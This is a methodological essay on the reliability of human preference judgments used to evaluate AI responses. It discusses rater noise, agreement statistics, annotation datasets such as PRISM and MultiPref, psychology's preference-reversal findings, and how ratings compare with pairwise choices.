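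Platforms can't make ordinary users repeat a comparison, so Cai and Li assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone. Under that assumption, a user who picks the stronger model only half the time looks inattentive, but someone who likes the weaker model's short answers and would choose them again could have the same record. Cai and Li suggest clustering users when their prompts differ, which would help only if the clusters also captured users' tastes.

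### From nine raters to one

Researchers who can't repeat questions can still measure how much raters agree with each other. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 exchanges from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated their replies. New participants rated two responses per exchange on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number. Half read the responses and half heard them in a synthetic voice. With about nine raters per response, the intraclass correlation of the average rating was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text.

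Those figures describe a panel. The *Spearman-Brown formula* connects the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ raters to the reliability $R_1$ of one rater:

$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_1=\frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k}$$

For audio, with an average of 9.2 raters, this gives

$$R_1=\frac{0.806}{9.2-8.2\times0.806}=0.31$$

For text, with 8.9 raters, it gives 0.24. Broukhim and colleagues' direct estimates for a single rater are the same to two decimal places, and the difference between audio and text is small enough to be chance. The formula also works forwards:

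| Raters averaged | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

With one judgment per item, only about a quarter of the variance in text ratings would come from the responses, and the rest from the raters. Averaging three to five judgments would raise the responses' share to 49–61%. The formula behind these estimates applies to anything that a study averages over. Ai and colleagues, for example, split their test items in half and used the formula to estimate the reliability of the preference scores from the whole set.

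Like an agreement rate, a single-rater reliability of 0.24 can't distinguish erratic raters from raters with different tastes, because each participant rated a response only once. This is often unclear from descriptions of the statistic. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines the reliability of an average as the share of variance that reflects "genuine differences between pairs rather than reader noise". But that calculation counts a reader's lasting preference for plain prose as "reader noise", along with any lapse of attention.

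The coefficient also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters together reached 0.996 on another rating task, which implies a single-rater reliability of 0.97. The raters may have been unusually careful, or the responses may have differed so much in quality that careful reading hardly mattered. If the variance in quality among Broukhim and colleagues' audio responses had been four times as large, with the same rater noise and the same stable differences between raters, single-rater reliability would have risen from 0.31 to 0.64.

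A good reliability coefficient for single responses does not guarantee reliable choices between them. Some of the variance that raters share may come from both responses being good in some exchanges and both being poor in others, which cancels out when the two are compared. Broukhim and colleagues' audio and text panels chose the same winner on only 53 of the 100 exchanges. The researchers attribute this to the change of medium, but panels of nine may also have been too small to measure the difference between two responses reliably.

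### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for contradictions in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

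| Dataset | Pairs | Inconsistent | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

Neither rate measures test-retest agreement. PRISM annotators rated responses, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response both times. In the other 71, a person gave different scores to different responses, which may accurately reflect their opinions. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold included 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% counted as inconsistent.

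The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. The paper's breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, the annotator correctly rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher. The other three pairs worded equivalent requests differently, so they isolate noise better. On these pairs, 29% of the scores were more than 15 points apart and 16.7% were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The differences on these pairs still combine noise with reactions to the wording.

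The closest thing to a real repeat is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which the same person rated the same response by the same model to the same prompt, and gave scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
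| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread or misunderstood something | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

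The 57% figure for non-attitudes can't be applied to preference data as a whole, because all 44 cases in the table were included for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each type is among consistent answers. Calculating an overall rate would also require including the identical exchanges that got similar scores.

The coders relied on judgment to sort the cases. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and they decided that nobody could about a greeting. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as support for their categories, but the coding rule made it very likely. A person who mildly liked the reply to "Hello" and moved the slider carelessly could also have produced ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and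 colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain their results because inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Those checks rule out the least careful raters, but not occasional lapses.

### The majorities that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Using PluriHarms, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

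Seventeen out of 150 prompts is 11.3%. Adding the 11 gives 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two counts. If so, part of it comes from keeping only the *inconsistent* annotators, which is the opposite of the filter the claim describes.

The measure of inconsistency is also a doubtful proxy for noise. It is the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues wrote prompts at eleven levels of harm, so an annotator who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will have a high variance within the theme, while one who gives every mention of privacy the same score will look consistent. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model of the measure, themes account for about 51% of the variance left after adjusting for annotators' characteristics, and annotators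 for 11%. We would expect this if the measure largely reflected the mix of prompts in each theme.

The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that noise in these data is biased towards leniency. It is equally plausible that the filter selects strict people, whose severity is a stable difference rather than noise. Some flips would occur with any split of the annotators, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. Splitting the annotators at random many times would show how many flips to expect by chance.

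### Reasons for disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about what disagreement means. They studied two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people who could call a tie or say whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, with three to five people rating each response from 1 to 5, and the team treated the difference between a person's two ratings as a preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, which is over 30% across the two.

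To find out why, the team read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and drew up ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new examples from each, sometimes giving one example several causes. These were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
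| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that over 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

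Zhang and colleagues have good reasons to discount noise. They excluded pairs where every rater had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference, the cases in which one would expect the most wavering. The three-day repeats support this expectation, since slight preferences survived less often than strong ones. They also report a stricter category, in which each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, that covers 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. When the three team members labelled causes independently, their kappa was just under 0.6, so they were not simply inventing explanations.

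### Would they say it again?

None of this shows that the raters would repeat their answers. Most pairs of responses differ in length, and length is a plausible reason to like or dislike a response. If a rater clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, a reader could still attribute the choice to length, because one response has 356 words and the other has 53.

The list of causes also had no category for rater noise, such as a rater misreading the question or giving an answer they would change the next day. Its "errors" category refers to mistakes in the responses, such as made-up facts, so a team using the list could never attribute a disagreement to rater noise. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, nevertheless cite the study as showing that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error. They argue more broadly that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement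 for its own sake, and they acknowledge that telling it apart from error remains a practical challenge.

The amount of disagreement can't rule out noise either. Suppose four raters share the same stable preference, and each answer matches it with probability 0.8, as in the three-day repeats. All four will agree on only $0.8^4+0.2^4=41\%$ of pairs, leaving disagreement on the other 59%. An error rate of 12% would be enough to produce the 39% disagreement in MultiPref, ignoring ties and the excluded pairs. Opposing strong preferences are harder to attribute to noise, since each of the four raters would have to strongly favour the wrong response at least 3% of the time to produce the 11%. Careless clicking could conceivably cause that many errors, but differences in taste are a more natural explanation for many of these cases.

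Excluding slight preferences removes a pair only if every rater had a slight preference or a tie. If one rater significantly prefers A and three slightly prefer B, the pair stays in, even though some of those three might change their minds.

A real difference in style can cause noise. If response A is thorough and response B is quick to read, a rater who values both may prefer A when they have time and B when they don't. The label "length" would correctly identify what made the pair hard, but the rater's answer would still change from one day to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues would call this a constructed preference.

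Two checks would strengthen Zhang and colleagues' case without new data. Labelling pairs on which raters agreed would show whether length differences are more common among pairs on which they disagreed. Researchers could also check whether the rater who preferred the short necklace answer chose short answers elsewhere. This requires rater identifiers, but it would test for a stable preference without asking anyone to repeat a question.

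### Evidence that tastes last

Other datasets provide evidence of stable differences. In PluriHarms, people who had more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. A passing lapse of attention can't depend on someone's education, so this variation must be stable. On their own, annotators' characteristics explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, rising to 6.9% when Li and colleagues included interactions between them. These figures underestimate the total stable variation, since people can have lasting tastes that no trait on a questionnaire predicts. Some of the variation comes from how severely people rate in general, which would cancel out in a pairwise choice. However, Li and colleagues also found that some traits slightly changed how much weight people gave to a particular harm, such as harm to children, and this could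 change which of two responses a person prefers.

Qiu and colleagues' similarity study includes repeat ratings and has several raters per item. When annotators rated meaning a second time, all 24 repeat ratings were within one point of the original, which suggests a true rate of at least 88%. Two different annotators were within one point of each other only 81.5% of the time. If noise were the only source of variation, the two rates should be about equal. The gap therefore suggests that annotators have lasting differences in what they count as the same meaning, unless the repeat ratings were closer because annotators remembered their original ones.

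*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether people stand by their reasons. It introduced the language inference dataset that Chew and colleagues later analysed. In a second round, the annotators still accepted 88.6% of the explanations they had written for their labels, though 37.6% of the items contained at least one error by their own later judgment. Removing the answers they no longer accepted raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so a good deal of disagreement remained among the answers they still accepted.

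However, accepting an old answer is easier than giving it again. A majority of the other annotators accepted 82.8% of the explanations, including many for labels they hadn't chosen. A person who finds two readings of an ambiguous sentence reasonable might choose either one next time.

### Combining repeats with agreement

With both a repeat rate and an agreement rate, a team can estimate how often raters' underlying preferences differ. Let $m$ be the rate at which raters repeat their own choices, $a$ the rate at which two raters agree, and $s$ the chance that their stable preferences coincide. If all answers have the same error rate, then

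$$a=ms+(1-m)(1-s)\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{a+m-1}{2m-1}$$

Broukhim and colleagues quote a 63% agreement rate between raters from earlier work on helpfulness and harmlessness. If those raters gave the same answer 68% of the time when shown a pair again, $s$ is 0.86, so their stable preferences differed on 14% of pairs and noise caused most of the disagreement. If they gave the same answer 90% of the time, their stable preferences differed on 34% of pairs, and those differences caused most of the disagreement.

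For summarisation, Broukhim and colleagues quote agreement between raters of 73% to 77%. With a repeat rate of 68%, $s$ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Those raters must have been more consistent than the ten people in the three-day study, so a repeat rate from one task can't be used for another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has no figure for agreement between raters to use with its own repeat rate, because each pair was about one participant's life and only that participant judged it.

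Collecting repeat judgments is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats are too few to judge one annotator's consistency, because a match rate of 68% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Pooling 500 repeats across a team would reduce that to about 2 points. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five annotators make 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, and 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

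## Why people answer differently when the question changes form

Repeating a question shows how much a rater's answers vary by chance, but only for that question in that form. Treating ratings and choices as interchangeable assumes *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should put the options in the same order. For example, *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) explains that someone who prefers A to B should demand a higher price to part with A. Psychologists have known since the late 1960s that people often violate this principle and tend to do so in a predictable direction.

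### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known violations involve gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

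In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. No money changed hands. These are the results for six pairs:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

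When students chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time, a pattern called *preference reversal*. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Students who reversed reported preferring the safe bet just as strongly as those who priced it higher, so they weren't indifferent between the two bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. This inflates the price of a bet with a $16 prize much more than that of a bet with a $4 prize. A choice between bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs and asked for buying prices, supports this account because people judged the same bets by different features when bidding and choosing. The ratio between the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with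 how many people bid more for the long shot, but at −0.03 with how many chose the safe bet. The difference between the possible losses correlated at 0.82 with choices and had no differential effect on bids.

The effect also appeared when people played for real money. In a third experiment, with 14 carefully trained students, 32% of answers were reversals in the usual direction and 5% were reversals in the opposite direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

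None of these rates can be applied to AI responses, because the researchers designed the pairs to produce reversals. They also compared choices with prices, not with ratings. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like their choices, depended mainly on the probabilities. The classic reversal is therefore weak evidence that ratings and choices disagree.

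### Could it be random error?

A person who errs in one of the two tasks will also appear to reverse, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether noise could explain their results. Suppose a share $p$ of answers come from people who truly prefer the safe bet, and that people give the wrong answer with probability $r$ when choosing and $s$ when pricing. A reversal requires exactly one error, so the chance of choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher is

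$$p(1-r)s+(1-p)r(1-s)$$

Call the four cells of the table $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, reading across each row. The model then implies

$$p(1-p)=\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The left side can't exceed 0.25, but the table gives 0.29. The other two experiments also gave values above 0.25, so no value of $p$ fits.

This test rules out only errors that are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. Pricing errors may be lopsided, because a price of $10 looks defensible for the long shot but is an obvious mistake for the safe bet. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) shows that noisy choices can also create a lopsided pattern. In its illustration, people like the two bets equally but have a vaguer idea of what the long shot is worth. When they choose between a bet and a fairly generous sure sum, they take the long shot 27% of the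 time and the safe bet 7% of the time. The chance that someone picks the long shot over the sum, the sum over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot is $0.27\times0.93\times0.5=12.6\%$. The chance of the opposite cycle is $0.5\times0.07\times0.73=2.6\%$. The first cycle is therefore nearly five times as common as the second, even though nobody has inconsistent underlying preferences.

Some economists think error explains most of the effect. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) reanalysed existing experiments and found that when the payment scheme rewarded truthful answers, a model of stable preferences plus error fitted the data as well as any model could. In *Preference Reversals and Induced Risk Preferences*, the same researchers used rewards to make people more or less willing to take risks, which greatly reduced the reversal rate and could even produce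 the opposite pattern. In *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, Schmidt and Hey (2004) gave people the same bets on five occasions. They classified a considerable fraction of reversals as pricing errors and found that choice errors played only a minor role.

Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment is the best reply, because it repeated both tasks with the same 184 people. The safe bet had an 80% chance of paying £12, and the long shot had a 25% chance of paying £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, four times per sum, and the point at which they switched to the sure sum gave a value for the bet. Finally, they stated a value for each bet directly four times, under a payment rule meant to reward honesty.

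| Source of the value | Mean for long shot | Mean for safe bet | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | £6.55 | £8.18 | 12 people | 1 person |
| Direct valuation, median of four | £18.32 | £8.87 | 117 people | 1 person |

Answers were noisy, since only 16 people stated the same value every time for both bets. Taking the median of four answers should have reduced the effect of random errors, but the reversals remained. And 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times, a pattern that someone choosing at random would produce with a probability of 1 in 256.

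*Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (2015) attributes preference reversals partly to the form of the question and partly to random choice. It also found that more error-prone behaviour could go with fewer reversals, which is hard to explain by error alone. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, studied choices between future payments and found about as many reversals as earlier work had, even after adjusting for variable and imprecise answers.

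Noise therefore probably explains some reversals but not the whole pattern. Berg and colleagues' result also depends on payments that reward truthful answers. Such payments are hard to arrange for preference data because nobody can check a rating against the rater's real opinion.

### Consistent answers that still conflict

The same person can show the same preference reversal every time. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic's study, one student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. But he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A test-retest check within either format would have missed the reversal, because he ranked the bets consistently within each one.

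Loomes and Pogrebna found the same thing on a larger scale. People who stated a high value for one long shot tended to do so for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between a person's stated value for a long shot and the value implied by their choices was only 0.17. High reliability within one format is therefore weak evidence that another format would produce the same answers.

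Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and pointed out the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the experimenter explained a *money pump*, a series of trades in which they would buy the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for less. The other two refused to change their answers.

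Results like these led psychologists to propose *preference construction*, the idea that people work out a preference when asked for it instead of looking up one they already have. Tversky considered the effect of elicitation methods perhaps the main evidence for this view. If it is correct, a person may have no single preference that both formats could measure. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as their baseline but decline to call them the true preferences. Similarly, a gap between ratings and choices of AI responses doesn't by itself show that either format is biased.

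### The most important attribute counts for more in a choice

Trade-offs between qualities have a close equivalent in preference data, unlike prices and bets. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choice with *matching*, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. In one problem, the first of two road safety programmes would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the second would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% picked the first.

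Other people saw the problem with a figure missing. Someone who says the first programme would need to cost $30 million to be as good as the second must prefer the second when the first costs $55 million. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for the first programme. This is the *prominence effect*, in which the most important attribute, here safety, has more influence on choices than on matching. Choosing the safer option is easy to justify, whereas in matching people have to work out how much money a given improvement in safety is worth.

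*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* compared several formats and found that people favoured the option that was better on the main attribute most often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one. They favoured it least often in matching and when they gave monetary values, with rating scales in between. On this evidence, a graded pairwise choice should behave much like a simple one, and switching from choice to ratings should have a smaller effect than switching to matching.

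### Side by side or one at a time

Switching from ratings to choices often changes how many options a person sees at once, as well as how they answer. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes these two changes. It calls seeing the options side by side *joint evaluation* and seeing them one at a time *separate evaluation*.

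Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the question the same and varied only what people saw. He asked 112 students how much they would pay a programmer who was going to work in a language called KY. One candidate had more experience and the other had better grades, on a five-point scale. Their average offers were:

| | 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 |
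|---|---|---|
| Side by side | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One at a time | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The gap in the first row could be chance ($p=0.1$), but the change between the rows is highly significant. The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. Seeing both candidates made it obvious that one had seven times the experience of the other. According to Hsee's *evaluability hypothesis*, an attribute that is hard to judge alone gains weight when people compare two options.

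Hsee tested the idea by making an attribute easier to judge. One CD player had less distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Students who saw both players offered more for the low-distortion one ($228 against $204), but students who saw only one player offered less for it ($212 against $256). He told another group that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. This group offered more for the low-distortion player in both conditions, so the reversal disappeared. Hsee argues that the prominence effect can't explain this, because learning the range of an attribute shouldn't change how important it is.

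Separate evaluation can lead to clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that, when judging each set separately, people valued a set of 24 intact dishes above one with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. Extra intact dishes shouldn't make a set worse, so this is format bias. But joint evaluation isn't always better, because it can draw attention to a difference that nobody would notice in ordinary use, and chatbot users usually see one answer at a time.

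Some of the effect in the gambling studies may have the same cause, since people usually chose between bets in pairs but priced them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varied the task (choosing or pricing) independently of whether people saw the bets together. In both tasks, people preferred the riskier bets when they evaluated bets one at a time and the less risky ones when they evaluated them together. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students similarly said that his view of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

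### What this means for a pair of AI responses

For example, one new answer to the photosynthesis question might describe eight ways plants adapt to light but have two spelling mistakes, while another describes four ways and has no mistakes. A rater who sees either answer alone will notice its spelling but may not know whether it describes many adaptations or few. A rater who sees both can tell what the shorter list leaves out.

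Suppose the extra adaptations are worth 0.2 points to the fuller answer in separate ratings and 0.8 points side by side, while its spelling mistakes cost it 0.4 points in both formats. The fuller answer then loses by 0.2 points in separate ratings and wins by 0.4 side by side. In the measurement model, the quality difference shared across the two formats is 0.1, and the format-by-item term, which adding raters would not remove, is −0.3 for separate ratings and +0.3 for side-by-side judgments.

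Guidelines could widen or narrow the gap. If a company tells raters that completeness matters more than polish, the prominence effect should push choices further towards the fuller answer. If Hsee's result for CD players applies here, telling raters that answers to this prompt usually cover between two and ten adaptations should narrow the gap.

A study that compares separate ratings with pairwise choices changes both the scale and the number of responses in view:

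| | One response in view | Two responses in view |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Separate rating | Side-by-side rating |
| Verdict | Accept or reject | Pairwise choice |

Comparing side-by-side ratings with pairwise choices would isolate the effect of the scale. Having one rater score the responses in turn falls between separate and joint evaluation because, as Hsee and colleagues point out, people may remember the earlier option and compare the later one with it.

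### Rating errors that subtraction removes

Rating scales also have errors of their own. A *response style* is a person's habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever they are judging. Let $v_j$ be a rater's opinion of response $j$. A simple model of the score they give it is

$$x_{rj}=a_r+b_r v_j+c_{rj}$$

Here $a_r$ is the rater's leniency, $b_r$ is how widely they spread their scores, and $c_{rj}$ is a shift caused by the items they saw earlier. Subtracting the score for B from the score for A gives

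$$x_{rA}-x_{rB}=b_r(v_A-v_B)+(c_{rA}-c_{rB})$$

Leniency has disappeared, but the other two errors have not.

| Error | Example | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency or severity | One rater gives 5 and 4, another gives 3 and 2 | Cancels, unless scores hit the end of the scale |
| Avoidance of extremes | A rater never uses 1 or 5 | The gap shrinks but keeps its direction, or rounds to a tie |
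| Individual use of the scale | For one rater, the step from 4 to 5 is much bigger than the step from 3 to 4 | The direction usually survives, but the size is distorted |
| Anchoring on earlier items | An average answer looks good after a terrible one | Cancels only if both responses shift equally |

The top of the scale matters because many AI responses are good. If a lenient rater would like to give two responses a 6 and a 5 but the scale stops at 5, both get a 5 and the preference is lost.

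Some people spread their scores more widely than others, which becomes a problem when a team averages score gaps across raters. If two cautious raters put A ahead by one point and a third, who uses the whole scale, puts B ahead by three, the average favours B by a third of a point. In pairwise choices, A would win two votes to one. Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation can help, but this requires rater identifiers and assumes that the raters saw similar mixes of responses.

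Anchoring favours A if A comes right after a terrible answer and B comes after A. Random ordering stops this from helping the same response every time, though it adds noise to individual judgments. Anchoring may change the size of the gaps between ratings more than their direction. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that context changed the spacing of people's judgments of gambles but hardly changed their order, whereas the response mode did change the order.

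Subtracting one score from the other can't undo the effects of evaluating the answers separately either. If a rater overlooked the missing adaptations when scoring the neater answer, the difference between the scores won't reflect them.

### What a forced choice adds and leaves out

A pairwise choice avoids the problems of a numerical scale, but the order of the responses can affect it. Suppose the true Bradley-Terry gap between A and B is 0.5, so that raters should choose A 62% of the time, and that appearing first adds 0.4 to a response's score. Raters will choose A 71% of the time when it comes first and 52% of the time when it comes second. If A always comes first, the fitted gap will be 0.9. If the order is random, A's overall share is 62% and the fitted gap is 0.48, close to the true value, but each individual choice still contains the position effect. Side-by-side ratings can have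 the same problem, and subtracting one rating from the other won't remove it, because only one response gets the bonus.

Psychometricians call scores *ipsative* when they show only how a person's answers compare with that person's other answers. Pairwise choices and rankings are ipsative, so they don't record the absolute level of quality.

Ipsative scores have a fixed total, which distorts the correlations between them. The ranks of four responses always add up to 10, so one response can move up only if another moves down. Suppose a team ranks $k$ chatbots on many prompts, and that each chatbot's rank has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The total never varies, so if $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two chatbots' ranks,

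$$k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\bar\rho\sigma^2=0\qquad\text{so}\qquad\bar\rho=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The average correlation is −0.33 with four chatbots and −1 with two, even if the chatbots all do well on the same easy prompts and badly on the same hard ones. These values follow from the arithmetic of ranking, so they can't be used to judge whether the chatbots have similar strengths.

Subtracting one rating from the other removes a rater's leniency, but it also removes any record of whether either response was good enough to use, since ratings of 5 and 4 give the same difference as ratings of 2 and 1. A team that needs to know both which response is better and whether it is good enough can ask raters to choose a response and then score the winner.

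## Ratings compared with pairwise choices

People can reverse their preferences between bets, job candidates and CD players when the form of the question changes. Three studies have looked for a similar effect with AI responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) collected ratings from one group and pairwise choices from another. Wang and colleagues had the same people rate two responses and then choose between them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) used AI models as judges and tested how easily a change of style could alter their judgments in each format.

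Ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs in the first study but correlated at 0.90 in the second. Much of this difference comes from how the studies were designed.

| Study | Raters | Same raters in both formats | Responses in view during rating | Main obstacle to isolating the format effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Crowd workers | No | One | Rater noise, and differences between the two groups |
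| Wang and colleagues | Contracted annotators | Yes, in one sitting | Two | Carry-over from the ratings to the choice |
| Tripathi and colleagues | AI models | Yes | One | Scores that rarely separate two responses |

### Where the 60% comes from

Bansal and colleagues studied 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They recruited 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. Thirteen saw one response at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw both responses and either chose one or called them equal. (The paper uses "rankings" for these choices.) Four people judged each item in each format, and the main analysis pooled three of them. The response with the higher pooled rating counted as the preferred one, so both formats produced one of three verdicts:

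| | Choices: tie | Choices: response 1 | Choices: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The ratings and pairwise choices had matching results for 40.6% of pairs. Another 45.0% were tied in one format only, which accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreements. In 14.2% of pairs, the ratings favoured one response and the choices favoured the other.

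The number of ties depends on details of the design that have little to do with anyone's preferences. The choice screen labelled the tie option "Use Sparingly", whereas people who rated one response at a time couldn't know that they were creating a tie. Most responses scored above 4 and many got a perfect 7, which left little room to separate the good ones. Rounding also affects the number of ties. In Bansal and colleagues' worked examples, a response's score is the average of three ratings, rounded to a whole number. Averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6 and tie, while 5.33 and 5.67 become 5 and 6 and produce a winner, although the second pair is closer.

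### The missing baseline

Even two panels using the same format would disagree on many pairs, so the 60% needs a baseline. Bansal and colleagues provide an approximate one for the choice format by comparing a fourth rater's answers with the majority of the other three. Average agreement was 62.7%, counting a match as one point and a pair that only one side called a tie as half a point.

The same rule can be applied to the table above:

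$$40.6\%+\tfrac12\times45.0\%=63.1\%$$

So the choice panel agreed with the rating panel about as well as it agreed with one more person making choices. With 500 pairs, the 63.1% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the other figure probably has a similar one. The 60% disagreement therefore also includes rater noise, stable differences between raters, and any difference between the two groups of thirteen, so it is not a measure of the format effect alone.

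Both agreement figures are low. Calling every pair a tie would score 65.5% against the choice panel under the half-credit rule, which is higher than either figure. If the ratings and choices were unrelated but each format kept its overall share of ties and wins, the score would be about 56%.

However, the near match between 63.1% and 62.7% doesn't show that format has no effect. The first figure compares two panels of three, and the second compares one person with a panel of three. A panel is less noisy than a single person, so without a format effect the two panels should have agreed better. The hypothetical study from the section on splitting disagreement shows how much difference this can make:

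| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two panels of three, same format | 0.70 |
| One rater and a panel of three, same format | 0.55 |
| Two panels of three, different formats | 0.54 |

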